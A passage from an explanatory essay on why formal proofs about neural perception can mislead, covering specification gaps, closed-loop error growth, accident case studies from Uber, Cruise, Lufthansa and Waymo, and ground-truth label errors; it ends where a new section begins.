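Suppose Tiler has proved a bound of 2.65 units for this image. The specification gives the offset as 30, so the network's output must lie between 27.35 and 32.65. But the true offset is 33, so the output is wrong by at least 0.35 units (about 2 centimetres) and could be wrong by as much as 5.65 units (about 28 centimetres), even though the theorem is true and the network may be excellent.

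A different network could do better on the larger road, but only by doing worse on the specified one. Offsets of 30 and 33 produce the same image, so an estimator that uses only the image must give the same answer for both. Its worst error over the two cases is at least 1.5 units, and only an answer of 31.5 achieves this. A check on the image can't detect the problem either, because it must accept both cases or reject both. Telling them apart would require other information, such as a measurement of the camera's height.

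The error matters if the controller needs the offset in metres, either to compare it with a map or to keep a certain distance from a barrier. A controller that only has to keep to the middle of the lane would do equally well on either road, because the camera is 60% of the way from the centreline to the side line in both cases. This particular ambiguity would disappear if λ gave the position as a share of the lane's width.

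An engineer could classify the mistake as a wrong observation process, because g contains the wrong height and road size, or as a missing state, because S does not let them vary. The images are the same either way, but putting the variables into S shows how they affect the bound that can be proved. Suppose that S let the camera height and the road's dimensions grow together by up to 10%, while true offsets still stopped at 40. An image that now corresponds to an offset of 36.4 could then come from any offset between 36.4 and 40, so no network could have a proved global bound below 1.8 units. The theorem would be weaker than one for a fixed height and road, but it would apply to the car.

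On the standard road, the higher camera produces a different image. Dividing all the dimensions by 1.1 shows that it matches the image of a lane 45.5 units wide, taken from the specified height at an offset of 30. S contains no such road, so as long as the pixels are fine enough to show the difference, the image lies outside the verified input set and a run-time detector could flag it. Without a detector, the network has to estimate the offset from inconsistent cues, and the theorem doesn't establish which it will use. It would answer about 30 if it relied on the centreline and about 34.5 if it relied on the nearer side line.

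Experiments with a more realistic simulator suggest that camera height matters a great deal for networks trained at one height. Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, tested a detector that uses a single camera to locate vehicles in three dimensions. At its training height, it scored 53.8 on a strict measure of detection accuracy. The score fell to 9.5 with the camera 70 centimetres lower and to 7.2 with the camera 76 centimetres higher. On average, the detector overestimated distances by 53 centimetres with the lower camera and underestimated them by 63 with the higher one. One likely reason is that an object appears lower in the picture when the camera is higher, and the network has learned that lower means closer. Giving the detector the true distances raised its score to 34.8 at the lower height and 39.0 at the higher. These height changes are several times larger than the ten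 centimetres in the road example, so the results don't show how much damage that smaller change would do.

### How small errors grow in a closed loop

A bound for one image does not limit how far a car can stray over thousands of images. A car travelling at 30 metres a second drifts sideways by about half a metre every second if its network's estimate of the viewing angle is always off by 1° and its controller steers by that angle alone. This error is well within the 7.13° bound proved using Tiler, yet a camera that starts in the middle of a 2.5-metre lane crosses a lane line after about 2.4 seconds. A controller that also uses the offset would detect the drift and could hold the car at a steady distance from its intended path.

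Errors caused by a wrong specification are particularly likely to repeat from image to image. A camera mounted too high distorts every image in the same way, whereas random noise changes sign from one image to the next and partly cancels out.

Dean and colleagues analyse the feedback for vehicles with known linear dynamics. Let d be the largest deviation from the intended path, n the deviation that would occur with perfect perception, and E the largest perception error. Let Γ be the loop's gain, the most that one unit of perception error can add to the deviation. Then

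d ≤ n + ΓE.

A proof that E ≤ Δ throughout S gives d ≤ n + ΓΔ, provided the car stays in S. On Yang and Rinard's road, the middle of the lane is at offset 25 and S ends at 40, which leaves a margin of 15 units. If we ignore the angle and take n = 0, a controller with a gain of 4 can let the car drift up to 10.6 units from the middle when Δ is 2.65. If a specification error adds another 3 units to E, the limit rises to 22.6, which exceeds the margin. The car might then leave S, where even the larger bound doesn't apply.

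Perception errors also tend to increase as the vehicle moves away from the conditions in the training data. If the error is at most R on the training data and grows by at most κ for each unit of deviation, then E ≤ R + κd. Substituting this into the inequality for d gives

d ≤ (n + ΓR) / (1 − κΓ), as long as κΓ is below 1.

The result holds only if d also stays within the distance from the training data for which κ is valid. With n and R both equal to five centimetres and a gain Γ of 2, a κ of 0.1 allows a deviation of up to 19 centimetres, and a κ of 0.4 allows up to 75. At 0.5 the denominator is zero and there is no bound. The lack of a bound sometimes reflects a real risk of instability. Dean and colleagues describe a class of systems for which some error function with slope κ makes the loop unstable once κΓ reaches 1.

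They also compared controllers in a driving simulator. Controllers designed without regard to this feedback moved the car away from the training data until perception failed, while those designed to keep the product κΓ small kept the car close to that data. Whether a network is adequate can therefore depend on the controller used with it.

The calculation used to verify a loop can also accumulate error. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* points out that each step of such an analysis starts from the previous step's approximation. The computed set of states the car might reach can therefore widen even when the real car stays on course. This accumulated error makes the result more pessimistic, whereas an error in the specification can make it falsely reassuring.

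One way to transfer a closed-loop guarantee from a model to a system is to treat the gap between them as a disturbance that the controller must withstand. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) estimate a bound on the distance between a simple model's next state and the average next state in a detailed simulator. The bound varies with the state and the control input, and includes a Lipschitz term to cover the states between samples. When they reran a controller from earlier work that had treated the gap as deterministic rather than random, 44 of 1,000 simulated runs ended in a collision. Their new guarantee covers only the simulator, which they assume is close to reality. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) likewise acknowledges that its method would need further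 guarantees to apply to real scenes.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, calculate how likely their model is to fit a new environment. The model has a range for each probability of a perception error, and they prove that the system is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β for any values in these ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the chance, 1 − γ, that its true probabilities fall within the ranges. This lets them state, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system is safe there with a probability of at least 1 − β. If the new environment differs from the old one, the confidence falls, so the stated guarantee reflects the mismatch. However, the confidence can fall only in response to conditions that appear in the new data, which may not include a rare state that the designers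 also left out.

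## What have real systems done in situations their designers left out?

Some of the most detailed descriptions of omitted states are in accident reports. Nobody had formally verified the perception in any of the vehicles below, so these accidents don't refute any proof. But investigators often worked out what the designers had assumed, which lets us reconstruct a rough specification and consider whether the perception system would have passed verification against it. The reconstructions are partly guesswork, since no company is known to have written down an S, a g and a λ.

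### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system reported no sensor failures. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

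| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Static or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

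The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to follow the lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as static. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so each time it reclassified the woman crossing the road, it lost the evidence that she was moving.

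The software also gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crossing. Elsewhere, it could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, but only while it continuously classified them as pedestrians. The NTSB concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for the braking that Uber allowed to prevent the collision. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). It had been 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact. Under Uber's braking limits, it needed roughly 42 metres to stop from that speed, so a correct prediction at that point would have left enough room. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road because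 of her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

Suppose Uber's specification had covered only vehicles and bicycles that follow their lanes, and pedestrians at crossings. Engineers could have proved that the software predicts their paths correctly, because the specification would not have included a woman crossing elsewhere with a bicycle. Adding people who cross anywhere, including people pushing things, would have exposed the fault.

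To reveal the loss of tracking history, each state in the specification would also have to describe several seconds of movement rather than a single reading, because the fault lies in how the software combines one reading with the next. A proof about the path predictor alone would, in addition, have to let the incoming class change from one moment to the next. With those changes, the proof could have failed even for a cyclist riding straight across the road. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

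### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

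The Cruise car's software stopped tracking the pedestrian two seconds before the car hit her, although it still occasionally classified her correctly until 0.3 seconds before impact. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the car's body then hid all but her legs from its lidar. Her feet and lower legs were also visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. It recorded the collision as a side impact. When a wheel began to slip against her legs, the software treated this as a problem with the car's motion and stopped the car, without recognising that someone was trapped.

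Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the situation its designers left out as a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground in the path of the AV [autonomous vehicle]". The software was supposed to keep the car where it was after some collisions and pull over after many others. It made the wrong choice because it misidentified the type of impact. Koopman notes that the technical investigators found no hardware or software failure, so the system apparently worked as built.

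The collision detector could have been proved correct if S had contained only impacts with vehicles and upright pedestrians. Adding the person's height above the ground and their position relative to the car, including underneath it, would have exposed the fault. If the detector had used lidar alone, the larger S might have contained states it could not tell apart, since an empty road and a person hidden under the car can return the same distances. In that case, no software could have been proved correct. But the camera did show the woman's legs, so the car's sensors had collected enough information to tell the difference.

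The engineers could also have changed the requirement. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just struck a pedestrian and lost track of them should not move again without at least a decision by remote staff. To follow such a rule, the software would only have to keep a record that it had detected a pedestrian a moment earlier, even if it could not recognise a person under the car.

### An aircraft that had not officially landed

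Simple sensors can have the same problem. On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. The aircraft's computers decided whether it was on the ground before they allowed certain braking devices to work. The official investigation, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), gives the exact conditions:

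- The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, extended only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed by a load of at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels on both gears were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards, deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

The pilots had added 20 knots to the approach speed because of reported wind shear, and they banked the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left shock absorber did not compress far enough to register until nine seconds and 755 metres later. Until then neither condition for the spoilers was met, and the pilots had no way to override the computers. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger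 died.

The two shock absorbers together needed to carry only about a fifth of the aircraft's 59-tonne weight, but at that speed the wings were still carrying too much of it. The designers had used load and wheel speed to indicate whether the aircraft was on the runway, much as the designers of van Lamsweerde's automatic handbrake used engine speed to indicate whether the driver wanted to set off.

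If λ had only repeated the conditions on load and wheel speed, a proof of the software would have succeeded, because the computers did what their designers intended. To expose the problem, λ would have had to refer to actual contact with the runway, and S would have had to include fast, banked landings on a wet surface. The proof would then have failed for a state in which one landing gear was rolling on the runway and the other carried too little weight to register.

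It would not have settled what Airbus should do about it. The conditions are meant to keep the devices from deploying in flight, and a lower threshold makes in-flight deployment more likely. The Main Commission primarily blamed the crew's decisions and treated the design as a limit on their options. It recommended that Airbus study an emergency override.

### School buses, floodwater and a hidden police officer

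Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed recalls for several different kinds of omissions since late 2025. The first, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 vehicles whose software could stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and then drive on too early. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped.

Waymo's software had determined that the car should yield, but it also had a feature meant to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way, so the car moved off. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

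The designers had clearly planned for school buses, but they overlooked the case of a bus that is picking up children and also seems to be waiting for the car to move. Waymo could have proved both that the software detects school buses and that it gives way to priority vehicles without finding the conflict. To find it, a specification would have needed to include this combined state and require the car to stay still until the bus's signals stopped. Waymo would also have had to repeat the proofs after the August release, since a proof about the old software doesn't apply to the new version.

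Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, one of them stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a remote agent a prompt asking whether the bus had active signals. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the agent answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Any proof that relied on the agent would have had to assume the answer was right. In requirements engineering, that assumption is part of the domain knowledge D, and in this case it was false.

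The problem continued after the update. In November 2026, the road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the regulator's statement in a filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025. The inquiry has not reached a finding, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

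A crash at an intersection where police were directing traffic led to another recall. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the filing, adds that on 8 May 2026 the car stopped as directed, moved off after cross traffic blocked its view of the officer, and collided with another vehicle. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) probably describes the same crash, and gives a speed of 8 mph and no reported injuries.

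An intersection with no officer can produce the same image as one where a lorry is hiding an officer who has just told the car to wait. A proof could have succeeded if every officer in S was visible, but once S includes hidden officers, it can succeed only for software that retains the earlier signal. As in the Uber and Cruise cases, the software lost information it had already extracted from its sensors, and a specification that treats each moment separately would have missed all three failures.

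In another case, a car correctly perceived a hazard but did not stop for it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an unoccupied Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross on 20 April 2026. It slowed down but kept going. A proof about perception could have passed even if S had included flooded roads. Only a closed-loop specification that required the car to stop before such water would have exposed the fault. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped its cars from operating at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This shrinks S*, the set of states the car will meet, but does not change the software.

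Closed roads have been harder to handle. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) describes more than a dozen incidents from early April onwards in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It is hard to say whether the software would have passed verification, since that depends on which kinds of closure Waymo would have thought to include in the specification. AutoSpies counts 11 more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving across the country.

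An unfamiliar situation can also make a car stop when it should go. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out.

### Bugs in software that had been verified

The accidents can only suggest what a proof would have missed. Software that had proofs provides better evidence. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Such systems follow protocols, rules for keeping the copies consistent, which are notoriously easy to get wrong. The systems' developers had checked every step of their proofs by computer.

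Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation and looked for assumptions that might be false. They also ran the programs while a testing tool duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the operating system. Nine of these could make a server crash or hang.
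- Three were in the verification tools, and two of those could let an incorrect program pass.
- Two were in specifications.

Researchers searched the verified systems for more than eight months and found no protocol bugs. When they analysed known bugs in comparable unverified systems, they found many. The proofs were therefore effective, and the failures came from their assumptions.

Chapar's developers, for example, assumed a reliable network but sent updates with UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A single lost message could keep users from ever seeing an update, and a duplicated old one could overwrite newer data. In Verdi, a subtler bug made the server run out of stack memory, the working space for nested function calls, when another computer was recovering after falling more than 500,000 requests behind. The crash was in code the developers had generated from the verified program.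 Their proof did not account for stack memory, so it was an omitted variable, much like the height of a camera.

IronFleet shows how a specification can require too little. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the mechanism that kept the program from carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew the specification did not require this behaviour and did not consider it part of the property they had set out to prove, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. The unaltered program worked correctly, so whether this counts as a bug depends on what users thought the proof covered.

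Fonseca and colleagues turned this trick into a general test, in which a tool deliberately breaks parts of a program and checks whether the proof still goes through. If it does, the specification may be incomplete. An engineer could test a perception system the same way, by deleting a tracker's memory of earlier positions and running the proof again. If the proof still goes through, the specification does not require memory and would not have caught the fault in Uber's software. But the test can only find gaps around things the program already does. It would not have revealed that the 1960 warning system left out the moon, because that system had no code for handling the moon that a tool could break.

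Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know how many bugs they missed. Their results are probably optimistic for perception, because no manual lists everything a camera may encounter on a road. Engineers designed networks and disks, and manuals describe most of the ways they can fail, so Chapar's developers could have looked up that UDP loses messages.

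### Omissions that cause no accident

Accident reports are a biased sample of the situations that designers left out. Investigators examine such a situation only if a vehicle meets it, the system responds badly, and somebody notices. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. On those drives, it may have met many other situations that the designers had not considered, but that ended harmlessly because the operator took over or nobody was in the way.

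Testing is especially likely to miss rare situations. Cruise estimated that a dangerous collision like the one it had in San Francisco could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If such collisions occur independently, a million miles of test driving has a 90 to 99 percent chance of including none.

Whether anyone notices a failure also depends on whether it is recorded. The bus in the January incident in Austin had cameras to record vehicles that pass its stop arms, so there was evidence even though nobody was hurt. Few other situations on the road are recorded this way. Before the recall, Waymo had used its monitoring to trace the fault back to an event in September 2025 that led to no citation.

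Accident reports can also make omitted states look more dangerous than they are. A system may deal correctly with many states that its designers never listed, and no agency investigates those. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo as saying that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. We therefore cannot use accident reports to determine what share of omitted states is dangerous, or to compare a robotaxi's omissions with a human driver's mistakes.

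Hindsight makes the counterfactuals in this section look easier than they would have been. Adding a person under the car to S is easy once a car has dragged someone along the road. Beforehand, that state would have been one of a huge number of candidates, and each addition makes the proof harder. According to Koopman, Cruise employees used the words "insane hypothetical" when they discussed, after the crash, whether the software could have been expected to keep track of the pedestrian through the impact.

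## Where does the ground truth come from, and how can it be wrong?

On Yang and Rinard's simulated road, the program that draws the image also sets the camera's offset, so nobody has to measure it. On a real road, someone has to find the offset with an instrument or by looking at the picture. An error in a numerical ground truth value adds to the proved error bound, and a wrong class label can lead to a proof that guarantees a wrong classification. Each way of obtaining the ground truth has its own typical errors.

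### Simulators

A simulator provides exact ground truth for the scene it draws, but that scene may not match the real place. Developers of vision systems for landing aircraft generate images of real runways in virtual globes, which lay satellite photographs over a model of the terrain. The runway is just part of the photograph, so its corner coordinates must come from another source. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), a dataset of such images, the position error is usually a few metres, but it can be larger if someone has repainted the runway or the satellite imagery is misaligned. An error of three metres shifts the runway's apparent position by a tenth of a degree when seen from 1.7 kilometres away, and by a full degree from 170 metres.

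*LARD 2.0* therefore measures the corners again inside each virtual globe. It points a virtual camera straight down at the start of the runway, automatically detects the corners of the painted stripes, and keeps a separate list of positions for each image source. The labels then match the images, which is enough if the network only has to find the runway in the image. If the network has to give the aircraft's position on a map, a misaligned photograph still causes an error.

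The real footage in the original *LARD* (2023) includes landing videos from YouTube, which come with no information about the aircraft's position relative to the runway. Their labels record where the runway's four corners appear in the picture, so they can't show whether a network has estimated the distance correctly.

### Reference instruments

Driving datasets often use lidar to locate objects in three dimensions, and annotators draw boxes around the laser points. A typical lidar scan takes about a tenth of a second, and other vehicles keep moving during it. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an average speed of 11.12 metres a second for ten sequences from the Argoverse 2 dataset. At that speed, a vehicle travels about 1.1 metres during one scan. Annotators who treat the points as if they were all recorded at the same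 instant can put the box in the wrong place.

The errors were largest along the direction of travel and grew with the object's motion. They were biased in one direction in Argoverse 2 and in the opposite direction in another dataset, MAN TruckScenes. Biased errors don't average out over many examples. A network can learn the bias from its training data, and comparing its output with boxes from the same source won't reveal it.

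An instrument can also detect things that the camera cannot. *AutoVDC* (2025) identified 39 wrong annotations in a test set from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. Some were boxes around objects that were almost completely hidden in the image, although they may have been present in the three-dimensional data. Such a label can be correct and still be impossible to satisfy, because a street with a completely hidden car looks the same to the camera as one without it. Whoever writes λ has to choose whether it describes what is there or what the camera can show. The second choice makes a proof possible, but the rest of the system must then allow for hidden cars.

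### Human labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in the test sets of ten well-known image, text and sound datasets. They showed flagged examples to five people each, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. They estimated an average error rate of 3.3%, with 0.15% for the handwritten digits in MNIST and 5.83% for the validation photographs in ImageNet. These figures are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had not flagged.

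Street scenes are harder to label because each image contains many objects, and annotators can overlook some. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a Lyft driving dataset. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had people search images from the driving datasets KITTI and Cityscapes for unlabeled objects. At least 11 people judged the class of each object. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the original number of labels. "Clear objects" are at least 40 pixels high and have a class probability of at least 80%, based on the annotators' answers.

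| Error in the original labels | KITTI, all objects | KITTI, clear objects | Cityscapes, all objects | Cityscapes, clear objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 57.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Misplaced box | 18.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The 57.4% is misleading on its own because KITTI's creators deliberately left objects unlabelled in regions they marked "don't care", whereas the new annotators labelled everything they could see. The 2.4% is a better estimate of how often the original annotators missed something obvious. Experts found that the new labels were also missing 11.6% of the visible objects in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes.

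A dataset's conventions can affect a network as much as its mistakes do. Penquitt and colleagues tested one detector trained on KITTI's labels and measured its average precision, which rewards finding objects without false alarms. It scored 78.5 against the original labels and 27.3 against the new ones, probably because it had learned which objects KITTI's annotators left out. A proof that the detector always agreed with the original λ would also have certified those omissions.

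*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier audit, limited to KITTI's pedestrians, which found that at least 18% of the labels were missing or inaccurate. Software can help find such errors, but even the best automated methods missed up to 66% of them.

A 3% label error rate usually changes an average score only slightly, but a single wrong label can make a worst-case guarantee fail. A network that gives the true answer for that input fails verification, while one that repeats the wrong label can pass. The second outcome is a real possibility, since Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks tended to reproduce systematic label errors more than smaller ones did.

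### How a region around a correct label can certify a wrong answer

Proofs of local robustness assume that every image in the region around a labelled example should have the same label. Even if the example's label is right, some images in the region may show something else.

Let r(x) be the size of the smallest change to image x that makes people put it in another class. Suppose a proof shows that a network gives the same answer for every change to x of size up to ε. If ε is greater than r(x), at least one of those changes produces an image of another class. The network gives that image and x the same answer, so the proof guarantees that it is wrong about at least one of them.

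Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They targeted a 2019 classifier proven to give the labelled answer for at least 87% of the test images, even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within that limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

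Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit. The program succeeded with 37% of its images and the researcher with 88%. People all agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

On the program's 100 images, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct. It shows that the classifier's answer stays the same, but it is wrong to assume that the right answer does too.

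A classifier can be this stable if it first rounds every pixel to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to one or the other, so rounding at 0.5 would undo nearly any change of up to 0.4. This would make the classifier extremely robust, but it would also erase a grey stroke that turns a 3 into a 5 for a human reader.

Lowering the limit from 0.4 to 0.3 made alterations succeed less often, in 21% of the program's images and 26% of the handmade ones. A smaller limit doesn't solve the whole problem, though, because pixel differences are a poor measure of meaning. Replacing a small bird with a pineapple can change an image by the same amount as random noise that nobody notices, so a proof whose limit excludes the pineapple doesn't cover the noise either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure without this defect is as hard as the classification task itself,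 since anyone who had one could classify each new image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

### What has followed since 2020

*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that a network can become fairly robust both to altered images that should change its answer and to those that shouldn't, if it trains on both at once. The paper also found that an algorithm from earlier work mislabeled some altered images, and used human labels instead. The 2020 results for the certified classifier already relied on human judgements.

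The problem also occurs in colour photographs when the changes stay within a commonly used limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best classifier on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The classifier got 2,629 of the altered images wrong. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify those images, and the researchers concluded that 727 of them no longer fitted their labels. For 39% of those 727, most of the people chose the same label as the classifier.

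A network that kept the original label for those images would have scored better on the benchmark but been wrong by human standards. The three people were members of the research team, so the exact number is uncertain. The attack also targeted only one network, so we can't tell from the 727 images how many of the 10,000 regions contain an image of another class.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared people with four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist small changes. They generated 1,008 images that each made two of the classifiers confidently choose different classes, then asked 60 people which of the two classes fitted. Each classifier agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants predicted each person's answer at least 85% of the time.

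The figures near 50% partly reflect the design of the test. On every image, one classifier of the pair had to agree with the participant and the other had to disagree, so the four were bound to average about 50%. The figures do show that none of the four was consistently closer to human judgement. Results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, are more informative. These classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) likewise found only a weak average correlation between robustness and similarity to human vision, although some measures of similarity predicted robustness well.

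### Patterns of neuron activity

Regions around labelled examples can also be too small to be useful. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call the use of such regions "data as specification" and illustrate the problem with a handwritten 1 from the MNIST test set. This test image differed from the most similar training image by 0.53 in at least one pixel. The network misclassified an altered image within 0.2 of that training image, so no provable region around the training image could reach the test image.

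One approach specifies a class by what happens inside the network. A neuron with a ReLU is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. A digit's pattern consists of the neurons that are active in at least 99% of that digit's training images and those that are inactive in at least 99%. The other neurons may be active or inactive. A verifier then tries to prove that the network classifies every input matching the pattern as that digit.

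For the digit 1, the proof succeeded for every input that matches the pattern, however far it is from the training images. The pattern matched 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. For the other digits, the patterns matched between 71% and 82% of each digit's test images. Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can match the patterns of two digits at once.

The 99% threshold matters a great deal. At 100%, the pattern for the digit 1 included fewer neurons and matched 1,124 of the test images, but for any two digits, the researchers could construct an input that matched both patterns. At 90%, the pattern for 1 included more neurons and matched only 126 images. On CIFAR-10, they combined 90% patterns with regions ten times as wide as before and verified three of seven test cases, though each proof ruled out only one particular wrong class.

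This is an impressive increase in coverage, but the patterns aren't an independent source of truth, because they come from the network's own reaction to labelled images. If annotators consistently labelled scooter riders as pedestrians, the network could learn a stable pattern for that too, and the proof might well succeed. Across the ten digits, 24 test images matched the 99% pattern of a digit other than their label. Geng and colleagues show some that also look ambiguous or mislabelled to people, and they may be right to blame the labels, but the proof can't establish whether the label or the network is wrong.

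### Changes that people tolerate

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) derive the size of the region from human judgement. They argue that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the machine's either. They measure changes from 0 to 1 with a formula that estimates how much worse the image looks to people, rather than how much its pixels differ.

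The researchers applied eight kinds of change, such as frost, blur and altered brightness, to ImageNet pictures. About 2,000 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and said whether each one contained a car. They gave 80,000 answers, half of them about unaltered pictures. For each kind of change, the researchers then looked for the point at which people's accuracy dropped significantly, which was 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random variations in colour. They require that a network's accuracy not fall as long as the change stays below that point. A second requirement is that the consistency of the network's answers not fall below that point either, and this can be tested without labels.

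None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. Under frost, one standard network's accuracy fell from 99.57% to 99.07%. In the CIFAR-10 tests, another network's accuracy fell from 99.36% to 91.33% when the contrast changed.

These limits are better justified than an arbitrary ε, but they describe average performance. People's accuracy can stay level overall while a few pictures within the range become unrecognisable, and a proof that the model keeps its original answer for every picture would certify errors on those few. Hu and colleagues avoid this by requiring only that average accuracy stays the same, which they check on samples, so their result is a test rather than a worst-case guarantee.

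The limits also depend on the task and the pictures. The limit for contrast was 0.77 on ImageNet and 0.63 on the blurrier CIFAR-10 images. Human judgement can set a standard only for things people judge well by eye, which includes recognising a car but probably not estimating its distance to within half a metre.

### Answers that depend on the task

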